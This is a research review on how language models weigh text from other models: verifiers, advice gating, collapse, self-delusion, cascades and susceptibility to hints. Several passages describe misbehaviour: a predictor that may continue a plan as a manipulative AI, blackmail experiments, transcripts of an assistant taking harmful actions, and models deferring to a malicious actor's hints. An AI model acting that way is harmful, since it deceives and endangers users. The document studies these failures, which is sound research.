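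The general guarantee allows for an imperfect verifier. If the combined system finds no acceptable step in time, it answers "I don't know". With probability at least 1 − δ over its training, it gives an incorrect chain on at most a fraction ε_s of new problems and answers "I don't know" on at most a fraction (1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ. Here γ is the share of problems on which the generator has at least some fixed chance of a correct next step. The error rates ε_s and ε_c shrink with more training and depend on the limits on soundness and completeness mistakes. If the verifier never makes soundness mistakes, ε_s = 0.

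The verifier has to train on situations that its own verdicts produce. Balcan and colleagues construct a generator that behaves well until the verifier rejects a correct step, after which it often proposes one particular faulty step. A verifier trained on a perfect verifier's interactions never encounters this behavior, because a perfect verifier doesn't reject correct steps. In their example, a verifier trained this way must either reject a constant share of correct steps or have a soundness error on the order of D/m, where m is the number of training examples and D is the VC dimension of the class, a measure of how many distinctions it can draw. Training the verifier on its own interactions reduces the soundness error to about 1/m. For D = 100 and m = 10,000, the error falls from 1% to 0.01%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

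Many supplied outputs can't be checked locally. The correctness of a summary entry depends on a history that the recipient usually no longer has. For instance, a step verifier in place of Singh and Pawar's reviewing model could not reliably have caught the false cost figure. Nor could a step verifier reliably check a forecast of events that haven't happened yet. A bare answer is formally a chain with one step, but judging that step may take as much work as solving the problem. A preamble that makes no claim contains nothing for a verifier to judge.

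Checking reasoning is also a problem when its early steps are missing. The definition requires a verifier to be right about a step only when all earlier steps are correct, and after the first error its output can be anything. If a summary replaces the first half of a derivation with a false conclusion, there is no guarantee that the verifier's verdicts on the second half are right. Balcan and colleagues also point out that their definition doesn't require progress unless the expert demands it, so a chain of valid steps may never reach a solution.

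### Scoring a suggestion

A recipient that can't check whether a supplied output is true may still be able to judge whether to follow it. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) distinguishes two ways to use advice. Informative advice changes what the recipient believes about its surroundings, so the recipient must know how likely the source is to give each piece of advice in each situation. Candidate-only advice adds an action to consider, which the recipient scores with its own estimates, giving no weight to the fact that it was recommended.

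Their agent keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of each action. It follows advice only if the suggested action's lower bound is no more than a set tolerance below the highest upper bound of any action. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1, the agent's own choice is worth between 0.4 and 0.6, and the suggestion is worth between 0.70 and 0.75. The highest upper bound is 0.75, so the suggestion needs a lower bound of at least 0.65, and it passes with 0.70. A suggestion worth anything from 0.3 to 0.9 fails, even though it might be the better action. If all the bounds are correct, any suggestion that passes is within 0.1 of the best action, no matter how unreliable the source is. The agent also compares the suggestion with its own plan and keeps the plan if it looks better.

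The agent uses a separate test to decide whether to ask for advice at all. It predicts the possible replies, works out what it would do after each, and estimates the average gain over not asking. It then subtracts a margin for error and asks only if the remaining gain is at least the price of the call. Because this test is separate from the decision to act on the advice, the agent doesn't automatically follow advice just because it was cheap to get.

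Shihab and colleagues tried this on BabyAI, a set of simple navigation tasks in a grid world, with small Qwen models as advisers. In one task, an agent that never asked scored 0.093, and one that asked the smaller adviser at every step scored 0.056. An agent that used the asking test scored 0.122 and made 75 calls, compared with 3,408 for the agent that always asked. In the other task, the agent that always asked again did much worse than the one that never asked, and the selective agent did no better than an agent without an adviser.

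The gain seems to have come from asking rarely, since an agent that made the same number of calls early in training did about as well. The formal guarantee doesn't cover the useful results, which came from a narrower error margin than it requires. The required margin was so wide that the agent would never have asked.

The test on execution was useful but made many mistakes. When the researchers deliberately corrupted some of the advice, the agent still followed about 47% of the bad suggestions and rejected about a third of the good ones. With half the advice corrupted, turning the test off slightly raised the score, probably because the good suggestions it rejected mattered more than the bad ones it blocked. That trade-off would be different where a single bad action can do irreversible harm.

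Treating an output only as a candidate also discards any information the source has that the recipient lacks. In a small artificial task where the adviser's reliability was known exactly, an agent without advice scored 0.457, one that treated advice as a candidate scored 0.566, and one that also updated its beliefs scored 0.620. The ranges for the last two scores overlap, so the advantage of updating is uncertain. A language model's reliability is seldom known that well, and Shihab and colleagues used the Qwen models only as sources of candidates throughout. The method suits a proposed command or plan, which the recipient can score. It doesn't help with a summary's claim about what happened earlier, because the recipient needs that claim to make its estimates.

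### Choosing a preamble by its effect

Some supplied text matters only for its effect on the model that reads it. A preamble of general advice, for instance, might help on one kind of problem and hurt on another, and reading the preamble won't show which. *FLEx* (Avsian, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose such text by measuring its effect.

The method starts with problems that have known answers. It groups a model's mistakes by similarity and picks a typical one from each group, 4 to 11 in all. A person writes an explanation of each chosen mistake and revises it until the model answers that problem correctly after reading it. GPT-4o mini then writes 50 summaries of the explanations, and one of them goes in front of every new problem.

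Avsian and colleagues choose among the 50 summaries by recording how each summary and each verified explanation shifts the internal state of the model that will read the text. They pick the summary whose shifts are closest in direction to those of the explanations, giving more weight to common kinds of mistake. They use accuracy before this step, when they keep only explanations that fixed an answer, and after it, when they test the result on new problems, but not to rank the summaries.

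The table gives the average change in accuracy from ordinary step-by-step prompting, in percentage points, for eleven models. CounterBench tests counterfactual reasoning, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and ReasonIF tests whether a model follows instructions while it reasons.

| Text before the problem | CounterBench | GSM8K | ReasonIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked summary | +8.7 | +1.6 | +12.0 |
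| Middle-ranked summary | +2.8 | −0.6 | +5.8 |
| Lowest-ranked summary | −0.1 | −2.1 | +2.1 |
| Summary of unverified explanations | −2.5 | −8.3 | −0.5 |

All the ranked summaries came from the same verified explanations, so the choice of summary alone accounts for a difference of 4 to 10 points. The bottom row is harder to interpret because GPT-4o mini wrote the unverified explanations and people wrote the verified ones. Any difference there could come from checking, human authorship or both.

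A preamble that works for one model may be less useful to another. Avsian and colleagues built ten preambles, each summarizing another model's mistakes, and gave them to a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Nine raised its CounterBench score, by 0.9 to 6.7 points, and the tenth lowered it by 0.1. A preamble summarizing its own mistakes raised the score by 8.1 points.

This procedure tests whether an explanation is useful, so a false one would pass if it happened to lead the model to the right answer, and it could then mislead the model on other kinds of problems. The procedure also requires a person's time and a set of solved problems. That effort is worthwhile for a preamble the model will read thousands of times, but hardly for a summary one agent will use once.

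### Training on earlier outputs

The same uncertainty arises when a model trains on earlier outputs. If each generation trains on whatever the previous one wrote, quality tends to decline, a process called model collapse. This resembles replay, except that the errors end up in the weights. Selecting which outputs to train on can prevent the decline. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) examines how much outside correction this takes.

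In each round of the method, the current model writes k answers to every question in a fixed set. A checker looks for a correct answer among them and adds it to the training data. Questions without a correct answer go to an outside source, such as a person, which need only be right on a fraction β of whatever questions it receives. Its answers enter the training data unchecked, and together they get a fixed total weight α, however few questions are left. The next model then trains on everything collected so far.

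Amin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 1/T, the model answers a random question from the set correctly with probability at least 1 − ε after T rounds, provided that

T ≥ log(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1 and k ≥ (2 log T + log N)/β,

where N is the number of questions. For 7,000 questions, an outside source that is right one time in ten, and a target of 95% accuracy with α = 0.05, this means 58 rounds with 170 answers per question in each. So nine out of ten outside answers can be wrong.

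The proof works because the checker lets correct answers accumulate in the data. When the outside source gets a question right, the next model gives that answer with probability at least β, except on a shrinking share of questions. In 170 attempts, it will very likely produce the answer again, and the checker then adds it to the data as a confirmed example. Confirmed examples build up over the rounds, while unchecked answers never exceed a fixed weight in any round. If β or α were zero, a model that began with only wrong answers could not improve.

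However, the result requires the checker to recognise a correct answer from the model every time. The outside source has to maintain its rate β on the hardest remaining questions, where a person might well do worse. The learner also has to reproduce its training data exactly, even rare examples, and the theorem covers only questions in the training set.

Amin and colleagues ran the method for five rounds on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The figures show the model's accuracy on new problems from GSM8K and from MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

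| Training data | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| The model's answers, unselected | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Only the model's correct answers | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| Correct answers plus outside answers | 44.6% | 32.8% |

Selection turned a decline into a large gain. The outside answers added 7.5 points in mathematics and hardly anything in programming, which had only 374 training problems. But the "outside source" was the original Gemma model, which made many attempts at each question, and the researchers used the known answers to pick out the correct ones. The new information therefore came from the answer key. These experiments show how much an exact checker can do, but they are weaker evidence of how well a poor human source would work.

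Amin and colleagues leave imperfect checkers to future work. They mention that Yunzhen Feng and others had explained collapse for simpler models, such as linear classifiers. As a rough calculation, suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and the checker passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. About 53% of the answers that pass are correct. If the next model reproduces that mix and the process repeats, the share rises to 84% and then 96%, so even a mediocre checker is enough here. But suppose a wrong answer to another question looks convincing, and the checker passes it 90% of the time and the correct answer only 20%. A model that starts at 80% correct on that question falls to 47% after one round and 16% after two. A recipient that relies on the same checker will see the share of accepted answers rise as accuracy falls with each round.

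## Why a predictor can mistake earlier outputs for evidence

An earlier output can be evidence even if a language model can't verify it, but what it is evidence of depends on what its author knew. Language models learn mostly from human text, whose authors often had good reasons for what they wrote. Earlier model outputs may instead be guesses, and a model that reads them can mistake those guesses for knowledge.

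### A guess that looks like knowledge

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind any of four doors. A model trains on recordings of people who know where the prize is and always open the right door. The recordings show which door each person opened and what was behind it, but not how the person knew. The model correctly learns that people open each door a quarter of the time and always win.

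Then the model plays. It gives each door a probability of ¼ of hiding the prize, so it picks one at random, say door 2, and this choice becomes part of its input. In the recordings, people opened door 2 with probability 1 if the prize was there and 0 otherwise. Bayes' rule therefore gives door 2 a probability of (1 × ¼)/(1 × ¼ + 0 + 0 + 0) = 1. The model's probability for door 2 has risen from ¼ to 1 before the door is open, and the same would have happened with any other door.

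*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this a self-delusion and illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The paper's remedy is to treat the model's own choice as an intervention, meaning an act that the hidden fact did not influence. The model picks door 2 with probability ¼ wherever the prize is, so Bayes' rule now puts the probability that the prize is behind door 2 at (¼ × ¼)/(4 × ¼ × ¼) = ¼. The model can still learn about the prize from what it finds behind the door, but not from its own choice.

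The remedy depends on knowing what causes what. If a host waited for the choice and then put the prize behind the chosen door, the choice really would determine where the prize is.

Feedback doesn't always correct the error. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrators know which is best and play it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is not the best, so the probability that it is the best should fall from 20% to 8%. But a demonstrator would be six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it were the best. A model that treats its own choice as a demonstrator's therefore raises the probability to 33%, and to 50% after a second loss on the same machine.

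In three simulated runs of twenty rounds, this player settled on a wrong machine twice. When it treated its choices as interventions, it ended up choosing mostly the best machine in all three runs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran a similar game for 2,000 rounds. In some settings the imitator repeated its first random choice in every round, so it was right in only a fifth of the games. It was less likely to do this when the demonstrators were less reliable, because it then treated each choice as weaker evidence.

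The size of the error depends on where the information about the hidden fact comes from. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) predicts little delusion if most of that information comes from outcomes, and a lot if most comes from the demonstrators' choices. Its example is drivers who slow down because they have heard a forecast of ice. A self-driving car that learned from them without hearing the forecast could conclude from its own high speed that the road is free of ice.

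### How much a supplied output is worth

Text can cause the same error. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a language model doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Its input now contains the claim that Maxwell is the author. People who name a paper's author usually know who wrote it, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a chatbot should treat the user's words as observations and its own earlier words as interventions.

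An output from another model may be partial evidence, weaker than a fully informed choice but stronger than an intervention, which carries no information about the right answer. Suppose one of four equally likely doors is right, and an earlier model knew which one half the time and guessed at random otherwise. It would choose the right door with probability 5/8 and each wrong door with probability 1/8. A later model that sees it choose door 2 should then give door 2 a probability of 5/8. Treating the earlier model as fully informed gives 1, and treating its choice as an intervention gives 1/4.

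So the recipient has to estimate how likely this particular author was to write the text in each possible case. An intervention is the extreme, where the text is equally likely in every case. These likelihoods can differ between entries in the same summary, as they did for Emmanuel College's merger and the invented gold rush in the *CompAct-Bench* run.

### Why training on one's own guesses helps

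Training on recordings of the model's own games can remove the delusion. The prize is behind the chosen door in only a quarter of those games, so a model that keeps predicting certain success incurs a very large log loss. More recordings of experts won't help, because the model already predicts experts as well as anyone could without knowing what the experts know.

Douglas and colleagues tested this on a padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings for the first ten never changed, while those for the last five were random in each game. They first trained a small model on games by players who knew the whole code, then trained it further on its own games, labelled with whether the lock had opened. The model's delusion, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions of success and the true frequencies, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model found the code about as often as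 before (17.1% of the time, compared with 16.3% earlier), but it no longer predicted that nearly every attempt would work.

When a model's guesses return to the training data, they need labels showing how they turned out. Without labels, they look like additional writing by experts. Ortega and colleagues warn that training on such text only reinforces the model's delusion that its own guesses are evidence.

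Their own method requires an expert during training. The model acts, the expert says what they would have done, and the training loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action. The game then continues from the model's action. Recordings can't replace the expert, because a recording of someone opening door 3 doesn't show what would have followed door 2. Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings can be enough, but only if there are infinitely many, each is infinitely long, the hidden fact stays fixed, and every action recurs endlessly in every situation. Swamy and colleagues prove that an agent trained on its own actions eventually reaches expert performance if the history reveals the hidden fact and the agent can recover from early mistakes, which it can't do if it has deleted its only copy of the data.

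Modern chatbots train on their own outputs, scored by people or automatic tests. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this may reduce delusion in language models too, but they tested only small models on simple games. Even if it does, the training teaches a model how reliable its own guesses are, so a summary from a model that guesses more often or about other things could still mislead it.

The model also has to tell its own words from other people's. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that chatbots do this to some extent. The study measured entropy, which is low when a model concentrates its predictions on a few possible next words. Each of five chatbots had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading another model's answers to the same questions. A model with no training beyond prediction showed no such difference. The gap was negligible in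 models with about two billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about seventy billion.

This doesn't show that the delusion has gone. A model that detected its own guess should give it less weight as evidence, but the experiment found only greater confidence about the next word. A model can predict exactly how it will continue a sentence about Maxwell without predicting the paper's author any more accurately.

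Experiments with inserted sentences give mixed results. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about a move on a grid, added one sentence claiming, without argument, that its second choice was correct, and then made it choose immediately. The model always switched to that move when it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, and it switched 62.5% of the time even when that probability was at least 0.95. But in *Thought Branches* (2025), handwritten sentences meant to discourage a model from blackmail had almost no effect, while sentences the model itself might plausibly have written had a larger effect. The tasks are too different to say why the results differ, though the first model had no chance to reconsider before choosing.

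### Counting the same evidence twice

An earlier output can also mislead when it was based on good evidence. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and a document is four times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. The first model reads the document and arrives at odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. A second model reads the same document together with the first model's verdict. If it treats the two as independent evidence, it multiplies 4 by 4 and arrives at 16 to 1, or 94%.

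The right answer is still 80%. The first verdict follows from the document, so a reader who has the document learns nothing new from the verdict. The table shows two more models repeating the mistake. Each reads the document and every earlier verdict, then multiplies them all together. The last column gives the average log loss if such claims are true 80% of the time.

| Reader | Odds | Stated probability | Average loss in bits |
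|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 to 1 | 80% | 0.72 |
| Second | 16 to 1 | 94% | 0.89 |
| Third | 256 to 1 | 99.6% | 1.61 |
| Fourth | 65,536 to 1 | 99.998% | 3.20 |

Someone who ignored the document and always said 50% would lose 1 bit, so by the third reader, using the document is worse than ignoring it.

Multiplying is correct if the two models read different documents, each with a ratio of 4. If their reading partly overlaps, the recipient has to count the shared documents only once. For example, if each model read one document of its own and both read a third, all with a ratio of 2, the correct odds are 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1. A recipient can't make this correction unless the outputs list their sources, because a verdict alone doesn't show what the model read.

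### Cascades among careful readers

Readers who act in sequence can go wrong even if none of them counts any evidence twice. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, study people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has a private signal and sees what earlier people did, but not their signals. The same reasoning applies to models that each run a private test on a program and then accept or reject it. Suppose the program is equally likely to be good or bad, and each test is right 70% of the time.

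The first model follows its test, so the second can infer the result from its decision. If the second model's own test agrees, it makes the same decision. If not, the evidence is balanced and it chooses at random. Suppose both accept the program, but the third model's test indicates that it is bad. The two acceptances are about 3.05 times as likely for a good program as for a bad one, while the third test result favours a bad program by 7 to 3. The program still has a 57% chance of being good, so the third model accepts it whatever its test result. Its decision therefore reveals nothing about its test, which leaves the fourth model and every later one in the same position, a pattern called an informational cascade.

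The chance of a wrong cascade follows from the first two decisions. With a good program, there are three possibilities:

- Both accept it, with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595.
- Both reject it, with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195.
- They disagree, with probability 0.21. Their decisions cancel out, and the third model starts afresh.

A disagreement restarts the process, so 0.195/(0.595 + 0.195), or 24.7%, of cascades end in rejection. By symmetry, the same share of bad programs ends up accepted. After ten models, the chance that no cascade has started is about 1 in 2,400.

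A model that used only its own test would be right 70% of the time, and learning from its predecessors raises this to only 75.3%. If 101 models shared their test results and took the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 70,000 cases. This error rate holds only if the tests err independently, which may be far from true of models that read the same flawed summary.

If ten acceptances in a row come from a cascade that began with the first two models, the correct odds are about 3 to 1. An observer who mistook the decisions for independent tests would calculate odds of nearly 5,000 to 1.

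A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), discusses what makes cascades better or worse. If the first model's test is right 71% of the time and the others' 70%, the second model defers to the first when their results conflict, instead of tossing a coin. Every later model then copies the first too, and accuracy falls from 75.3% to 71%. The judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, avoided this by voting in reverse order of seniority. Cascades also rest on so little evidence that one new public test result can break them.

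Reporting a probability instead of a verdict can prevent a cascade, because each report then reveals the private signal behind it. Adding an "unsure" option may not help. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for "unsure", the first model's expected penalty is 0.3 if it follows its test and 0.25 if it answers "unsure". It therefore answers "unsure" whatever its test result, and so does every later model.

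### Inferring the author

A text also gives clues about what kind of author wrote it, and a predictor's guess about the author affects how it continues the text. Douglas and colleagues show this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and all other sequences lose. A model trains on games played by random players and then must predict the moves of a game that ended in a win.

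In one game in eight, the player starts with a diamond and wins, and in one in four, the player starts with a heart and wins. The model therefore starts with a heart two times out of three, although it would win every game that it started with a diamond. It chooses its first move as if a random player would make the rest. If it trains repeatedly on its own wins, the chance that it starts with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and approaches 1.

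In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) worry that a language model may infer that an AI wrote the text it is given. They treat the model as a predictor that infers what most likely produced a text and then predicts what would come next. If a supplied plan looks AI-written, the best prediction of the next paragraph is whatever that AI would write, even if it is malicious. For example, suppose a model starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that a manipulative AI wrote the plan, and the plan has features that are 100 times as common in such an AI's writing as in other plans. The probability rises to about 9%, so a faithful predictor would continue as a manipulative AI in about one run in eleven, and its users might not notice.

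The inference that an AI wrote the text may be correct, unlike the error with the doors, because an AI often did write it. Checking the facts doesn't help, since every claim in the plan could be true. Hubinger and colleagues propose choosing the surrounding text so that the model predicts a human author, which is hard when the task is to continue another model's work.

The argument depends on two assumptions, that the model is a predictor and that it continues text in the character of the apparent author. Hubinger and colleagues find the first assumption plausible for current language models but are unsure whether it holds after training on human feedback. Even a pure predictor need not write like the author of a summary in the user's turn, because the next turn is a reply.

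Training beyond prediction seems to weaken the second assumption. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a chatbot's entropy was lowest when it both wrote and read text as its default assistant, which suggests that it favours one character over the others it could play. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether inserted text determines the continuation. For questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as independent games over blockbusters, they put an unfinished argument for the opposite choice into the model's own reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference 48.6% of the time. A predictor that simply continued in the apparent author's character should have returned to it much less often.

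But a predictor that expects its assistant character to think again would behave the same way, so the result can't show whether the model is still predicting. A taste in games is also a much milder test than a manipulative AI's plan. Wang and colleagues came closer to that by using transcripts in which an assistant had already taken harmful actions. In 88% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 said when asked afterwards that the earlier messages weren't its own. The researchers had no comparable transcripts that the model had written, so the model may have been rejecting the behaviour without recognising that someone else wrote the text. In ordinary coding transcripts, its judgements about authorship relied partly on hidden formatting tags, which another model's output could easily lack.

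## How models respond to wrong hints and faulty reasoning from others

Bayes' rule determines how far a model should move towards a supplied answer, given how reliable its author is. In experiments, models often rely on text they would have done better to ignore, whether it is a single sentence that names an answer or reasoning from another run.

### A professor, a friend and a dog

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested three small reasoning models on 800 questions each from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge with four options per question. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM families and have roughly two to three billion parameters. Some prompts added a hint such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?" Others named a friend or a professor instead of the dog. The researchers picked the hinted option without regard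 to whether it was right.

Guo and colleagues had each model answer every question hundreds of times with and without the hint to estimate how often it chose the hinted option. They measured the hint's influence as a shift in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing that option. A shift of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever the starting probability. The table gives the mean shifts for two of the models and shows how each shift would change the probability of an option that a model would otherwise choose 20% of the time.

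| Hint | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma | 20% becomes (Qwen, Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor thinks it is X | +3.9 | +3.4 | 92%, 88% |
| Dog thinks it is X | +2.4 | +2.1 | 73%, 67% |
| Malicious actor thinks it is X | +0.4 | +0.4 | 28%, 28% |
| Professor thinks it is not X | −3.1 | −1.5 | 1%, 5% |

An opinion attributed to a friend had almost the same effect as one attributed to a dog. The average shift was roughly constant for options that a model would otherwise choose between 10% and 90% of the time, and the other three options stayed in nearly the same proportion to each other. The models therefore changed their answers much as Bayes' rule prescribes for evidence of a fixed strength, but they treated the opinions as unreasonably strong evidence. Qwen treated a dog's opinion as evidence favouring the named answer by 11 to 1.

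Because Qwen responds so strongly, a hint can greatly raise or lower its accuracy. Suppose Qwen would give the right answer 60% of the time, one wrong answer 20% of the time and the other two 10% each. If hints shift its answers by the average amount, a dog that names the right answer raises accuracy to 94%, and a dog that names the 20% answer lowers it to 20%. The dog would have to be right 54% of the time just to leave accuracy unchanged. On the three standards, Qwen does well on consistency here and very badly on robustness.

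The shifts varied a lot between questions, but when the dog's hint swayed a model on a question, the friend's hint usually did too. Users can therefore find weak spots in advance. Among the questions where the hint named a wrong answer, Guo and colleagues picked the 20% on which the friend's hint had swayed Qwen most. A malicious actor's hint made the wrong answer 19.1 percentage points more likely on those questions, compared with 5.9 points on a random selection.

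### Stated accuracy and warnings

The models may have been able to answer some of the questions themselves, so switching to a wrong answer may partly reflect a failure to check. Most tests of this kind share this weakness, because researchers need known answers to score the results. Guo and colleagues also ran a test that avoids the problem. They told the model that a predictor is right with probability r, otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, and has picked, for example, D. The predictor picks D with probability r if D is right and (1 − r)/3 if it isn't. The model's log-odds for D should therefore shift by log(3r/(1 − r)), whether or not it can work out the answer.

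| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | rules the answer out | +2.0 | +1.7 |
| 5% | −1.8 | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.7 | +1.6 |
| 50% | +1.1 | +2.9 | +1.6 |
| 95% | +4.0 | +4.0 | +1.9 |

A predictor with 25% accuracy is no better than chance, yet Qwen chose the predictor's answer 85% of the time, compared with 49% without the hint. Qwen's shift is about right for a predictor with 95% accuracy, but this looks like a coincidence, since Gemma's shift is far too small at that accuracy and both models overreact to poor predictors. Both models can move away from an answer, as they did when the professor ruled it out, but they failed to infer from a low accuracy figure that they should.

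Warnings helped more. In this test, the hint appeared inside a passage that looked like a page from a question-and-answer website, and nearly all the hints were wrong. Some prompts began with a sentence that called the excerpt untrusted and told the model not to rely on its answer. Without the warning, the average shift multiplied the odds of the hinted answer by between 7 and 39, depending on the model and the source. With the warning, the factor was between 3 and 8. The warning was therefore worth adding, but the models still didn't ignore the excerpt, which would have given a factor of 1. The website format itself increased the dog's influence on Gemma, with a shift of 3.2 compared with 1.9 for the plain sentence.

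The models' written reasoning suggests that in some runs they followed the hint because they took it as an instruction, even when it came from a malicious actor. Training may have encouraged this. Guo and colleagues trained a very small model on an artificial task with two sources of hints, one informative and one useless, and rewarded it for choosing the hinted answer from either. The useless source ended up having considerable influence on the model. The researchers can't tell whether this also happened to Qwen and Gemma, because they don't have access to the intermediate stages of those models' training.

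### Experts, majorities and tools

Sampling each answer hundreds of times is too expensive for large models, so evidence about them comes from simpler measurements. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested versions of Claude, GPT, Gemma and Qwen with hints that attributed a wrong answer to an AI, an expert, a majority or a student. It counted how often each model switched to the hinted answer on questions it had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. GPT switched 10.1% of the time, Claude 14.2%, Gemma 25.2% and Qwen 27.5%. Across the four models, the switch rate was 41.1% when the wrong answer was attributed to an expert and 12.5% when it was attributed to a majority.

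These figures show that the models aren't robust, but they don't show that deferring to experts is a bad policy. Under the neutral prompt, the four models were right on only 43% to 59% of the questions. If a real expert is right 90% of the time, a model that always deferred would do much better overall. It would also adopt every wrong answer the expert gave, so a test that supplies only wrong answers can't distinguish this sensible policy from gullibility.

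*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that seeing a candidate answer also made nine models discount their own view of the question. Their preference between the true answer and the candidate counted for only 20% to 65% of its usual weight, and the candidate got a direct boost as well. Attributing the candidate to a tool increased both effects. Guo and colleagues found hardly any such discount. The methods may explain the difference, because the models in Guo's study reasoned at length before answering, while *Evidence Integration* measured the discount from probabilities read directly at the point where the model states its answer.

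### When the supplied text contains reasoning

Models don't always use the reasoning that comes with a supplied answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave models with 3 and 8 billion parameters worked solutions in which the reasoning and the final answer line disagreed. The larger model answered correctly 98.7% of the time when the steps contained errors but the last line was right. It gave the wrong answer 64.7% of the time when only the last line was wrong, more often than the smaller model did. Tests that insert faulty reasoning may therefore mostly measure whether the text states an answer.

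Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, avoid this problem in their test of recovery. They interrupt a model's reasoning on questions it can already solve, insert "Wait. Let me think" and a segment of reasoning about a completely different question, and let the model continue. The segment is the first fifth of what the same model wrote about the other question, although segments from other models gave similar results. The original question stays in the input, so the model could notice that the segment doesn't belong.

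The researchers tested 15 open-weight models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters on 200 mathematics questions that every model had previously solved in all eight attempts. After the interruption, the models recovered 74.9% of the time on average, about 25 points less than if they had ignored the segment. The loss was about 41 points on coding questions.

Stronger models did not recover more reliably. The table shows five of the models. "Usual score" is the average on five mathematics benchmarks, "recovery" is the average over five insertion points, and the last two columns give results for segments inserted at the very start of the reasoning.

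| Model | Usual score | Recovery | Segment first | Segment after the opening paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% | 18.0% | 58.0% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3% | 69.8% | 21.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0% | 71.8% | 32.5% | 75.0% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% | 16.5% | 55.0% |

Most models recovered least often when the segment came first. The final column shows recovery when Li and Goyal kept the opening paragraph of the model's own reasoning, which usually just restates the question. Keeping it raised recovery for all 15 models when the segment came at the start, so restating the task before any supplied text seems an easy precaution. But when the segment came 80% of the way through, keeping the opening paragraph lowered recovery for 11 of the 15 models, for reasons that aren't clear.

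The second test measures guidance, or how much a model gains from another model's correct reasoning. It uses questions that a model solved at most once in eight attempts and begins the model's reasoning with the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's solution. On the shared mathematics questions, which were hard for all ten models tested, no model succeeded more than 9.2% of the time. On each model's own set of hard questions, the average was 26.7%, but 18.6% of the supplied segments already contained the right answer. Coding scores were higher, between 21% and 47% on the shared questions. However, when the supplied segments were long, most models did at least as well answering immediately as they did after reasoning further.

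A model that follows whatever it reads may fail both tests, because they use different questions. On the first test's easy questions, the model only has to ignore the supplied segment and solve the problem as it could alone. On the second test's hard questions, it has to continue a stronger model's solution, which may take skills it lacks. Li and Goyal also saw models reject a correct answer in the supplied text and move to a wrong one. The unfamiliar style of another model's reasoning probably doesn't explain these failures, because success stayed at 98% or more when models received guidance on questions they could solve alone. Making models trust supplied text more or less in general wouldn't solve both problems, since they need to keep some segments and drop others.

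A model can reach the right answer without correcting an error in its written reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted errors into solutions to school mathematics problems. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs) gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases while leaving the error in their written reasoning. They openly corrected the error in less than 6% of cases, compared with 42.7% for Qwen3-4B. A model that later receives this reasoning would get the error without the correction, which was never written down.

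### Training on failed beginnings

How a model learned to reason affects how well it recovers. Li and Goyal trained small models on only correct solutions from three teachers. The students of AM-Thinking-32B recovered less often than the others, although they did about as well on ordinary questions. The researchers then gave these students reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems itself and gets a reward for each right answer. The students' recovery rate rose by 15 to 29 points, which closed the gap.

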